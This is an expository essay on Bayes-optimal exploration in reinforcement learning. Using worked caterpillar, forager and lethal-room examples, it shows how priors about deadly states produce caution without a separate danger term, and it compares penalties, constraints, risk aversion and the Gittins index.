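# Does Bayes-optimal exploration produce caution without a separate danger term?

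## Learning and acting as one planning problem

Bayes-optimal exploration is the way of acting in an unfamiliar environment that earns the most reward on average, given what the agent believed about such environments beforehand. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as an animal or a program. The idea belongs to decision theory and to reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards, and it applies whenever an agent has to act before it knows the consequences. An animal at the mouth of an unexplored burrow may find food, nothing, or a predator inside. A robot in a new building may find a shortcut or a stairwell it could fall down. Each has to decide whether to go in based only on its beliefs.

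Many animals hesitate before entering a place that might be dangerous, such as an unfamiliar burrow, and engineers often want their machines to do the same. This caution may require a danger term, meaning anything added to the maximisation of expected reward to keep an agent from harm, such as a penalty, a constraint, a risk-averse objective or a fixed avoidance reflex. Or ordinary planning may be enough to produce it, as long as the agent considers the possibility that the burrow is lethal and weighs it by its probability. Deciding between these requires an exact definition of planning with incomplete knowledge.

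### States, rewards and beliefs

The standard model for a series of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards, and the future depends on the past only through the current state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed next to a bush. Its state is the plant it is on, and its two actions are to eat or to move to the other plant. Eating on the weed always gives a reward of 21, and moving gives a reward of −5. Eating on the bush gives 150 in one possible world and nothing in the other.

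A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.95, a meal worth 21 on the next step counts as 19.95 now, and a meal worth 21 on every step forever, starting now, adds up to 21/(1 − 0.95), or 420. The expected total is also 420 if future meals count in full but each step carries a 5% chance that everything ends, so one can also read a discount factor as a constant hazard.

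If the caterpillar knew which world it was in, standard methods would give it the best policy. Instead, it has only a prior, the probability it gives to each possible world before seeing any evidence. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten a richer source is nearby, so the prior is 0.1 for the rich bush and 0.9 for the bare one. After an observation, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

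The caterpillar learns all it needs to know about the bush from one bite, but evidence is usually less conclusive. Suppose a forager thinks that one burrow in ten holds a snake, and that a shed skin lies outside half of the burrows with snakes and 5% of those without. Seeing a skin raises the forager's probability of a snake from 0.1 to about 0.53, and seeing none lowers it to about 0.055.

### Why current beliefs alone explore too little

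An agent that sees only a small part of its environment settles for poor choices, while one that keeps gathering information gives up rewards. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this exploration-exploitation trade-off a crucial open problem in the field. The crudest response is to act at random some of the time, but this is slow, and they point out that it makes a real robot choose unsafe actions repeatedly.

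A more sensible-looking method uses the beliefs. Take each fixed policy, meaning one that assigns a single action to each place. Work out its return averaged over the worlds the agent thinks possible. Follow the best one, update the beliefs on whatever turns up, and repeat. Lidayan and colleagues call this certainty-equivalent behaviour, and they use it as a model of many common algorithms, which avoid the difficulty of planning over beliefs by acting as if beliefs stayed put. With two places and two actions the caterpillar has exactly four fixed policies, and with γ at 0.95 their values are these:

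| Fixed policy, starting on the weed | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Eat wherever it is | 420 |
| Eat on the weed, leave the bush if ever there | 420 |
| Go to the bush and stay there eating | 280 |
| Walk back and forth, never eating | −100 |

Walking to the bush is worth 280, which accounts for the loss from the walk and a one-in-ten chance of 150 on every later step. Staying on the weed is worth 420, so the caterpillar stays. It learns nothing about the bush there, so its beliefs don't change and it makes the same choice at every later step.

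An obvious alternative is for the caterpillar to go and look, then come back if it finds nothing. None of the four policies can represent this plan, because it requires different actions in the same place depending on what the caterpillar has learned.

### Making the belief part of the state

The remedy is to add the agent's current beliefs about the unknown MDP to the state. The resulting decision problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. For example, the state "on the bush" becomes "on the bush, thinking it 10% likely to be rich". The literature calls this pair of original state and beliefs a hyper-state.

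The actions stay the same, but the rewards and the chances of moving between places become averages over the possible worlds, each weighted by its current probability. Under the prior, a first bite of the bush is worth 0.1 × 150, or 15. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a convenient way to average the chances of moving when the states are few and distinct. For every state and action, the agent keeps a tally of where it ended up, and each destination's share of the tally is its predicted probability. A tally of two arrivals at a clearing and one in a swamp gives the clearing a probability of 2/3, and one more arrival at the clearing raises this to 3/4. The tally the agent starts with represents its prior.

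Once the agent has acted and seen the result, Bayes' rule fully determines its new belief, so only what it will see is random. The enlarged problem is therefore a proper MDP. In the original problem, the best policy depends on the whole history, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that it depends only on the current hyper-state once the belief is part of the state.

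Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separates ignorance, which shrinks as data come in, from chance in the world itself, which no amount of data removes. A BAMDP puts both into the same transition probabilities. For example, both of the caterpillar's possible worlds are deterministic, but in its BAMDP the outcome of the first bite of the bush is random, because the caterpillar doesn't yet know which world it is in. After that bite, everything is certain again. The agent can plan in this enlarged problem because it knows all the probabilities, which follow from its own beliefs.

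The equation it has to solve is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{\bar R(s,b,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',r}P(s',r\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big\}$$

Here s is the agent's current state and b is its belief. V*(s,b) is the highest expected return available from that state and belief, and the max over a picks the action that achieves it. R̄(s,b,a) is the immediate reward of that action, averaged under the belief, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r, and P is the probability of each pair under the current belief. Bayes' rule produces the new belief b′ from b after the agent observes s′ and r. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a slightly simpler version for problems where the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions,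 so the sum runs over next states alone.

The equation accounts for learning through the updated belief b′. A certainty-equivalent agent uses the old b instead, so it values the future as though it were going to learn nothing. The equation has no bonus for novelty and no penalty for danger. Information counts only through V*(s′,b′), so it has value only to the extent that it leads to better actions later. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent watching television, which may take in a great deal of information, but that information has zero value if none of it helps the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty stretch of a maze has positive value, because the agent can then confine its search to the rest.

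Lidayan and colleagues trace the idea of planning learning and acting together to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and to Martin's 1967 book. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also point to work in control engineering on "dual control", beginning with Feldbaum in 1961, which aimed to represent uncertainty about a system explicitly while controlling it. Most later papers use the Bayes-adaptive formulation from Duff's 2002 work. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from it, but adds rewards that depend on the agent's current belief.

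### What the caterpillar should do

With the belief in the state, the caterpillar can evaluate the plan that was missing from the table. It pays 5 to cross over and takes a bite. With probability 0.1 the bush is rich, and 150 on every step forever is worth 3,000. With probability 0.9 it gets nothing from the bite, pays 5 on the following step to walk back, and then eats weed for good, which from the moment of the failed bite is worth about 374. Averaged, standing at the bush about to take the first bite is worth

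0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637.

The caterpillar is one step away from that, so the whole plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600. Staying on the weed is worth 420, so the caterpillar should go and look. Lidayan and colleagues describe this as planning through one's own learning, meaning that the caterpillar evaluates a trip by what it will do once it knows what the trip reveals.

Going to the bush and walking back if the bite fails is worth 600, while going and staying regardless is worth 280. The two plans are identical until the bite fails, so the difference of 320 comes entirely from the walk back. If a bare bush were deadly, the caterpillar could not walk back, and the trip would again be worth 280. The value of information is the extra expected return an agent gets from being able to act on what a choice reveals, compared with the best it could do without that ability. The caterpillar's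 best alternative is to stay on the weed for 420, so the value of information here is about 180, which already accounts for the return lost by looking.

Certainty-equivalent reasoning also undervalues the bush when the caterpillar is already on it but has not yet taken a bite. The best fixed policy still has the caterpillar return to the weed on the next step whatever the bite reveals, so the bite is worth 15 plus the discounted value of returning, or 389. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, apparently by mistake, since their own terms add up to 389.) The true value is the 637 given above. Here the difference of 248 is the value of staying if the bush turns out to be rich.

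The amount of exploration follows from the beliefs, with nothing else to tune. If the caterpillar's other numbers stay the same, looking and staying are worth the same when the chance of a rich bush is about 2.8%, and the caterpillar goes only when the chance is higher. Patience also matters. With γ at 0.8 instead of 0.95, and the chance back at 10%, staying is worth 105 and looking about 100.5, so the impatient caterpillar never leaves the weed.

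### Optimal relative to a prior

A Bayes-optimal policy is a way of acting that maximizes expected return, averaged over the worlds the prior allows and counting all reward received while learning.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) covers programs that learn how to learn. One of its examples is a robot cook that has to find the pots and spices in an unfamiliar kitchen. In some applications, such a robot gets an unscored practice period, and only its performance afterwards counts. In others, its performance counts from the first step. The survey observes that unscored practice enables more risk-taking, because mistakes don't count against the agent. A Bayes-optimal agent in the sense used here has no unscored practice, and neither does a wild animal.

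A Bayes-optimal agent can average less than an agent that knows the truth. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that the expected performance of a fully informed agent is an upper limit, which the Bayesian agent reaches in special cases, such as when its prior allows only the true world. In the caterpillar example, a caterpillar that could tell the two worlds apart at birth would cross over only when the bush was rich, and would average about 662. The ignorant caterpillar averages 600, about 62 less, because it makes wasted trips to bare bushes.

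A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain by it, so, as Lidayan and colleagues remark, it does not always explore enough to find the best policy for the world it is actually in. The impatient caterpillar never checks the bush, so one time in ten it spends its life eating weed beside a bush that would give seven times as much reward per meal. Given its discounting and beliefs, a caterpillar that did check would still do worse on average.

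An agent that starts with poor beliefs is a harder case. A patient caterpillar (γ = 0.95) that initially gave the rich bush a 1% chance would also stay on the weed, and eating weed would never teach it that the true chance was 10%. Its behaviour would still be Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality requires only that the plan be optimal given the prior, however inaccurate the prior is.

### Why exact solutions are rarely feasible

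*Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) notes that ordinary dynamic programming can in principle solve a BAMDP, for instance by backwards induction, which starts from the last step and works back to the first. The difficulty is that the number of situations grows quickly, because each result the agent might see leads to a different belief, and each of those beliefs branches again on the next step. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if any state can follow any other, a planner looking t steps ahead faces as many reachable hyper-states as the number of ordinary states raised to the power t. With five states, that is nearly ten million hyper-states for ten steps and about 95 trillion for twenty.

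Some of these branches rejoin, because an agent that sees the same transitions in a different order ends up with the same tallies and therefore the same belief. Guez and colleagues say that merging such histories reduces the number of states considerably, though it brought only a marginal improvement in their own planner. The caterpillar's problem was easy because a single bite removed all uncertainty. With noisier evidence or more than a handful of places, most problems of practical interest can't be solved exactly, so real agents have to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy.

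## How a prior that includes lethal states produces caution

A choice between one familiar place and one unvisited room is small enough to solve exactly, even if the room might kill whoever enters it. Suppose the familiar place pays 1 on every step, so that with a discount factor of 0.95 staying there for good is worth 20. The agent has never been inside the room, and its prior allows three possibilities:

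- With probability 0.2 the room is rich. It pays 1.5 on every step, which is worth 30.
- With probability p the room is lethal. The agent can never leave and earns nothing more, so the room is worth 0.
- Otherwise the room is empty. The agent earns nothing for one step and then returns to the familiar place, which is worth 0.95 × 20, or 19.

The first step inside settles which kind of room it is. Averaged over the prior, entering is therefore worth

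0.2 × 30 + (0.8 − p) × 19 + p × 0 = 21.2 − 19p.

Staying is worth 20, so a Bayes-optimal agent enters only if p is below 1.2/19, or about 0.063. It goes in if it thinks the room has a 5% chance of being lethal, and it stays out at 7%. This is the same kind of calculation that led the caterpillar to the bush, but with death as a possible outcome. It contains no penalty for danger or rule against unfamiliar rooms.

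If the room could not kill, entering would be worth 21.2, which is 1.2 more than staying. The possibility of death subtracts an implicit danger penalty of 19p, which is the chance of death multiplied by the value of the future the agent would lose by dying. That future is worth 19 rather than 20 because an agent that survives a disappointing visit has still lost a step.

### How patience and stakes change the decision

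An agent with a higher discount factor loses more by dying but also gains more from a rich room. The table shows how the two effects combine.

| Discount factor | Value of staying | Value of entering | Enters if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 8 | 8 − 7p | never enters |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10.2 − 9p | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 21.2 − 19p | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 109.2 − 99p | 0.093 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the loss from death by about five but the gain from a harmless visit by almost eight, so the more patient agent accepts more risk. Below 0.875, the agent would stay out even if p were zero, because the likely loss of a step outweighs the possible gain from finding a rich room.

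However patient the agent is, it never accepts a risk above 0.1. As its patience grows without limit, a single wasted step stops mattering. The agent then compares a 0.2 chance of earning an extra 0.5 per step with a chance p of losing 1 per step, and the expected gain and loss are equal at p = 0.1.

If the discount factor represents a constant hazard, an agent with a 12.5% chance of dying on each step, wherever it is, gains nothing by exploring an otherwise safe room of this kind.

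The agent is also less cautious when the possible reward is larger. If the rich room gives a reward of 3 per step instead of 1.5, it is worth 60, and entering is worth 27.2 − 19p. The agent now accepts a risk of death of up to about 38%. The expected loss from danger is still 19p, but the gain from a harmless visit has risen from 1.2 to 7.2.

This kind of trade-off doesn't require uncertainty about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The dangerous one gives 2, but each time it is taken there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. With rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3. An agent that knows all this chooses the safe action,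 but it would choose the dangerous one if the reward were more than three times the safe reward.

When the agent can gather evidence from a distance, the best plan may be to wait. Suppose the forager thinks a burrow has a one-in-ten chance of holding a snake and is otherwise like the room. Going straight in is worth 19.3, less than staying away. The forager could instead spend one step in the familiar place, still earning 1, and look from there for a shed skin. About 90% of the time it sees no skin. The chance of a snake then falls to about 5.5%, the chance of a rich burrow rises to about 21%, and entering is worth about 20.3. If the forager sees a skin, it stays away. This plan is worth about 20.2, so the Bayes-optimal forager looks before it goes in.

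### Caution and three attitudes that resemble it

Caution means declining, delaying or shortening an exploratory action because of what the agent might lose. Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and pessimism can lead to the same behaviour, but for different reasons.

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) compares agents that choose between transparent boxes of coloured marbles, where the colour of a randomly drawn marble sets the payoff. In one case, the first box always gives 0, and the second gives an average of 0 with a variance of 1. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them because it considers only the average payoff, while a risk-averse agent chooses the certain 0.

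In their simple model of risk aversion, an option's value is its mean return minus some multiple of the variance. When p is zero, the room can't hurt the agent, and entering has a mean return of 21.2 and a variance of about 19.4, because the return is either 30 or 19. An agent that subtracts only a tenth of the variance values entering at about 19.3, so it stays out.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose an agent knows only that p is somewhere between 0 and 0.1. A Bayes-optimal agent that thinks every value in that range equally likely enters, because p averages 0.05 and entering is worth 20.25, the same as if the agent knew that p was 0.05. An ambiguity-averse agent, in the version Grau-Moya and colleagues use, keeps several priors and judges each option by the prior that gives it the lowest value. It takes p to be 0.1, values entering at 19.3 and stays out. *Infra-Bayesian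 Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) combines the two approaches in an agent that uses ordinary probabilities for the payoffs within safe worlds and within risky worlds, but gives no probability to the world being safe or risky.

*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) notes that a prior can encode either optimism or pessimism about unknown states. An agent that gives every unvisited room a 30% chance of being lethal may be far too pessimistic, but it still weighs risk against reward like any other Bayes-optimal agent, and it would enter the rich room if the reward there were 3 per step.

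No single pessimistic belief explains ambiguity aversion, though it can look like pessimism. Grau-Moya and colleagues take the argument from Daniel Ellsberg's work on human choices. Someone who avoids betting on red in an urn of unknown composition might expect it to hold few red marbles. They should then prefer that urn when the prize moves to green, yet people still choose the urn with known odds. Some regard this as irrational, while others defend it, arguing that it makes little sense to act confidently on an invented prior.

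### Four kinds of danger term

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides safety methods into those that change what counts as optimal and those that change how the agent explores. Danger terms can be divided more finely into penalties, constraints, changed objectives and fixed reflexes.

A penalty subtracts reward for harm, or for something that tends to lead to harm. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of penalizing a robot for bending a joint too far. They interpret such penalties as corrections for learning programs that initially overvalue risky states. An agent whose prior accurately reflects how often walking along an icy cliff edge ends in injury already gives the edge a low value, so a penalty counts the same danger twice. They give the related case of rewarding a program for avoiding surprises, which helps where unpredictable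 things are dangerous but leaves the program staring at a wall in safe environments.

A constraint limits the risk an agent may take, whatever the reward. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests such limits on agents that learn about their environment as they go. With a risk limit of 1%, an agent with a more accurate and confident prior was much less safe than one with a vaguer prior, probably because it correctly judged positions next to unsafe states to be less risky, entered those positions more often, and sometimes slipped. With the limit cut to 0.33%, the agent with the more accurate prior avoided unsafe states almost entirely and learned faster than in any other set-up.

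Changing the objective means replacing the average return with, for example, the worst case or a low quantile. Rigter warns that worst-case planning can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to protect against a very unlikely one. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes how judging actions by a fixed low quantile can produce a "self-confirming trap". The agent picks a safe action that reveals nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks that action again, even if exploring would be better in the true environment.

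A fixed reflex responds to a cue without comparing gains and losses. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of an agent that freezes when it has too many conflicting interpretations of its situation, whatever those interpretations predict. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) propose a similar but more flexible rule. Their algorithm acts only on inputs within a trusted distance of familiar ones and abstains on the rest. The trusted distance grows with the length of the task, so the rule partly reflects how much there is to gain from learning.

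Adding one term of each kind to the original room problem, with the rich room paying 1.5, gives these results:

| Danger term | Example | Enters the room if |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maximise expected return | p is below 6.3% |
| Penalty | Subtract 20 for dying | p is below 3.1% |
| Constraint | Allow at most a 1% chance of death | p is 1% or less |
| Changed objective | Mean minus a tenth of the variance | never |
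| Fixed reflex | Avoid unvisited rooms | never |

Each of these terms makes the agent safer but lowers its expected return, assuming the agent has the right p and solves the planning problem exactly.

### The argument in five premises

The general argument that Bayes-optimal exploration produces caution has five premises:

1. The prior gives unvisited states some chance of being lethal.
2. Being alive is worth more than being dead.
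3. Death is permanent.
4. The agent plans through its own learning.
5. Expected return is the right thing to maximise.

An agent that satisfies the first four premises and maximises expected return will reduce the value of each unvisited state by the chance of dying there times the future return it would lose. It will therefore avoid some states it would have entered had they been harmless. The premise about the right objective is needed only to claim that this is the right amount of caution.

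### Where the belief in danger comes from

The agent cannot use what it learns by entering a lethal room, so its estimate of p must come from its prior or from evidence it can collect safely. Liaw and Plaut illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings an unlimited reward and the other an unlimited loss. If nothing distinguishes them in advance, the agent can only guess. Any guarantee of doing well needs a further assumption, and Liaw and Plaut assume that similar situations have similar rewards.

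*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert's demonstrations don't reveal which states are safe to explore, so it gives the learner a separate prior over the cost of exploration. In a small test problem, the designers know which states are safe. For larger problems, the paper suggests identifying safe states from the behaviour of agents that are not experts but act safely.

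A belief in danger can also fade with experience. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. They prove that while AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it is following tends to zero, however dangerous that path is. This happens because surviving each step is more likely in a safe world than in a risky one, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

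For example, suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to a path being safe and 50% to it carrying a 10% chance of death on each step. After the agent survives ten steps, its probability that the path is dangerous falls to about 26%, and after thirty, to about 4%. The update is correct, but an agent that uses the path often will become steadily less cautious about it. Caution about dangers the agent has never tried does not fade in this way. AIXI never jumps off a cliff that it expects to be deadly, so it never gets the evidence that would change that expectation.

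### What being alive is worth

The agent avoids death only if living has a higher value than death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death when rewards are bounded and non-negative, and seeks it when they are bounded and negative.

The room example shows the reversal. If we subtract 2 from every reward the agent gets while alive but leave the reward for being dead at 0, the familiar place gives −1 a step, so staying is worth −20. The rich room gives −0.5 a step and the empty one −2, so entering is worth −18.8 + 21p. The agent enters at any p, and entering becomes more valuable as the room becomes more likely to be lethal. If we also lower the reward for being dead to −2 a step, entering is worth −18.8 − 19p, and the agent again enters only when p is below 0.063. Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the agent's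 choice, as long as the shift includes the reward for being dead.

Scoring death as zero is arguably already a danger term, because its effect depends on the scale chosen for the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward the agent gets while alive doesn't change its choices among options that can't kill it, but it halves the risk of death the agent will accept, from 6.3% to 3.1%. A 20-point penalty for dying has exactly the same effect. Martin and colleagues accordingly describe the range of rewards as setting the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself.

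Wyeth and Hutter supply a second argument. Some hypotheses in AIXI's prior stop making predictions at some point, which is usually interpreted as the agent's death. The two propose interpreting it instead as complete ignorance about what comes next. If rewards can be zero but never negative, a pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst whenever predictions stop, gives every plan the same value as an agent that scores death as zero.

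The two readings lead to different choices in the example with double reward, where a living agent always receives at least 1. If the worst that can follow the silence is a reward of 1 a step, the dangerous action is worth 4/3, and the agent takes it. If death is scored as zero, the agent refuses.

The zero reward after death may be an accurate description rather than a danger term. A dead animal eats nothing and a wrecked robot makes no deliveries, so if the rewards count meals or deliveries, nobody has added anything to make the agent afraid. The agent doesn't need a concept of death either. Martin and colleagues prove that every plan has the same value whether the agent's experience stops or continues in a permanent state with zero reward. A designer has to choose the size of a penalty, whereas the 19p in the room problem follows from the agent's beliefs and prospects.

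Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on where the reward scale comes from. If the rewards measure something with a natural zero, scoring death as zero adds nothing to the problem. If a designer picks the numbers, how far above zero they set ordinary life determines how much risk of death the agent will accept, so that choice can have the same effect as a penalty.

### When death is temporary

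Much of reinforcement learning theory leaves out permanent death. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that much of the field studies only environments where an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Liaw and Plaut observe that other work assumes the environment resets after each episode.

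An agent that returns after death is less cautious, or not cautious at all. If it reappears in the familiar place on the next step, it loses no more reward in a lethal room than in an empty one, so it enters at any p. If it reappears after ten steps without reward, death reduces its reward by about 7 instead of 19, and it accepts a risk of death of up to about 17%. An agent that remembers what happened can benefit from dying, because it will know to avoid that room in the next episode. If death is permanent, the agent can't use what it learned.

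### Why the agent has to foresee its own learning

The certainty-equivalent agent, which plans as if its beliefs will never change, also stays out of the original room. When p is small, its best plan that involves entering is to go in for one step and come out regardless of what it finds. That plan is worth 19.3 − 19p, which is less than the 20 it gets by staying out, even if p is zero. An agent that accounts for how its beliefs will change would value entering at 21.2 when p is zero. The certainty-equivalent agent would refuse even a harmless room, so its refusal isn't caution in the sense used here.

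When the possible reward is larger, an agent that does not foresee its own learning can overlook the danger altogether. If the rich room gave a reward of 6 a step, this agent's best plan would be to enter and stay whatever it found. That plan has a value of 24 whether the other 80% of the prior is all empty rooms or all lethal ones, because an agent that stays inside gets no reward in either. An agent that foresees its own learning plans to stay in a rich room and leave an empty one. It values entering at 39.2 if the other rooms are all empty and at 24 if they are all lethal, so its estimate includes what it would lose by dying.

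### Whether expected return is the right objective

Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor might reasonably prefer a milder treatment, even if most patients then do slightly worse. He also cites the argument that passengers would take little comfort in knowing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes.

The same worry arises if there are many unvisited rooms like the original one, each with an independent 5% chance of being lethal. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps trying new rooms until it finds a rich one. This plan is worth about 20.9, against 20 for staying put, but one agent in five dies before finding a rich room. Someone with a thousand cheap robots might accept that for a gain of about 4%, but someone with a single irreplaceable robot might not, unless its rewards already reflected how much they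 minded losing it. If the rewards didn't reflect that, they could use a risk-averse objective such as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases.

In the room problem, the agent also can't lose more by dying than the rest of its life is worth, so a large enough reward can outweigh any risk short of certain death. In Liaw and Plaut's model, acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. They show that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first round can have an infinite expected shortfall compared with the best choices. Maximizing expected reward then rules out acting blindly, without a separate safety requirement.

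Other standards can be more dangerous than maximizing expected return. One requires the agent to eventually behave optimally, from whatever situation it is then in, in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent meeting the strong form of this standard is certain either to be destroyed or to lose all access to anything that could destroy it, unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards forever. The agent has to keep trying everything, because any policy it abandons might have brought maximal rewards on the next attempt.

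A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another action gives 0 but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. With values scaled so that 1 means maximal reward forever, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of trying again is below 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so it never tries again. Nothing in this example can kill the agent, and exploring risks only lost reward. Adding a risk of death would give the agent a reason to stop sooner. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

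## The Gittins index and options that can kill

An agent that explores optimally has to stop exploring at some point, and in most problems nobody can calculate exactly when. The main exception is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, where a single formula identifies the Bayes-optimal choice. We can use it to calculate exactly how uncertainty changes the value of an option, first when the worst outcome is a wasted turn and then when it is death.

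### The multi-armed bandit

A bandit problem has several arms. On each step the agent pulls one arm, receives a reward, and sees that arm move to a new state, while the other arms stay as they were. For an agent that is still learning, an arm's state is the agent's belief about that arm, so a bandit is a BAMDP in which each pull changes the agent's beliefs about only one arm.

Suppose a forager can dig in a patch that it thinks is equally likely to be fertile or barren. In a fertile patch, each dig has an 80% chance of finding a grub worth 1. In a barren patch, there are no grubs. The first dig is therefore worth 0.4 on average. Finding a grub proves that the patch is fertile, while finding nothing lowers the chance that it is fertile from 1/2 to 1/6.

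The Gittins index rates each arm separately. It considers every possible rule for when to stop pulling the arm, and for each rule it divides the expected discounted reward by the expected discounted time:

$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau>0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^n r_n\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^n\right]}$$

Here x is the arm's current state, τ is the number of pulls before the rule stops, r_n is the reward from pull n, counting from zero, and sup is the highest ratio any stopping rule can reach. Discounted time weights step n by γ^n, the same weight a return gives the reward at that step, so with γ at 0.95, pulling an arm forever takes 20 units.

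The best rule for the patch is to dig once, stay permanently if there is a grub, and leave if there isn't. The first dig brings 0.4 on average. With probability 0.4 the forager finds a grub and stays, and its later digs are worth 0.8 × 19, or 15.2. The total reward is 0.4 + 0.4 × 15.2 = 6.48 and the discounted time is 1 + 0.4 × 19 = 8.6, so the ratio is about 0.753. Allowing a second dig after a failed first one lowers the ratio to about 0.727, and allowing more lowers it further, so the index is 0.753.

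Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the same number by comparing digging with a guaranteed reward. If the forager could receive a guaranteed 0.753 on every step instead of digging, it would be indifferent between the two. If the guaranteed reward were higher, it would not dig at all, and if it were lower, it would dig at least once.

### The index theorem

By the index theorem, a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest current index. If a familiar place yields 0.7 on every step, the forager should dig in the patch first, because the patch's index of 0.753 is higher. After a failed dig the patch's index falls to about 0.61, and the forager should go back to the familiar place. If the familiar place yielded only 0.6, the forager should dig a second time before giving up.

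With ten arms of ten states each, the theorem lets an agent work with a hundred indices instead of ten billion combinations of states. Scully and Terenin retell a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle, in which someone asks an eminent colleague how he would react to news that the bandit problem had been solved, and he replies that it isn't the kind of problem that can be solved.

The theorem works because an agent can treat a run of pulls as a single block. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) notes that the best stopping rule continues until the arm's index first drops below its starting value. Until then, the rest of the block has a ratio at least as good as the whole block's, since otherwise stopping earlier would have raised the ratio. An agent that has begun the best available block therefore has no reason to switch to another arm before it ends. *General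 Gittins index processes in discrete time* (El Karoui and Karatzas, 1993) proves the theorem even for arms whose future depends on their whole history.

Computing an index can still be hard. Scully and Terenin discuss coins with an unknown chance of landing heads, where the agent's belief depends on how many heads and tails it has seen. These counts can grow without limit, so the arm has infinitely many states, and practical methods only approximate or bound the index. For example, suppose every bias is equally likely at first, heads pays 1, and γ is 0.95. Flipping until the first tail then earns about 0.72 per unit of discounted time, so the index is at least that much, although the first flip has an expected payoff of only 0.5.

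### Why uncertainty raises an arm's index

An arm's index is never below its expected immediate reward. The index is the highest ratio over all stopping rules, and one of those rules is to pull once and stop, which has a ratio equal to the expected reward of that pull. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward the learning component. For the patch it is about 0.35.

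A second patch, known to yield a grub on 40% of digs, also has an expected immediate reward of 0.4, but its index is only 0.4 because the forager has nothing to learn about it. The uncertain patch is better because the forager can leave after one wasted dig if it seems barren, or keep digging there for the rest of its life if it is fertile.

The Pandora's box problem shows how far this preference can go. An agent pays to open closed boxes and finally keeps the contents of one open box. In Scully and Terenin's example, the agent starts with an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. The first closed box has a 1/2 chance of holding 14, the second has a 1/5 chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty.

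The index of a closed box is the sure prize the agent would have to hold already for opening the box to just break even. The first box has an index of 12, because a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 more is worth 1, the cost of opening it. The second has an index of 13, because a 1/5 chance of gaining 5 more is also worth 1. The agent should therefore open the second box first, even though its contents average 3.6 and the first box's average 7. That order yields 11.4 on average, and the reverse order yields 11.3. The second box is usually empty, but when it is, the agent loses only the cost of opening it.

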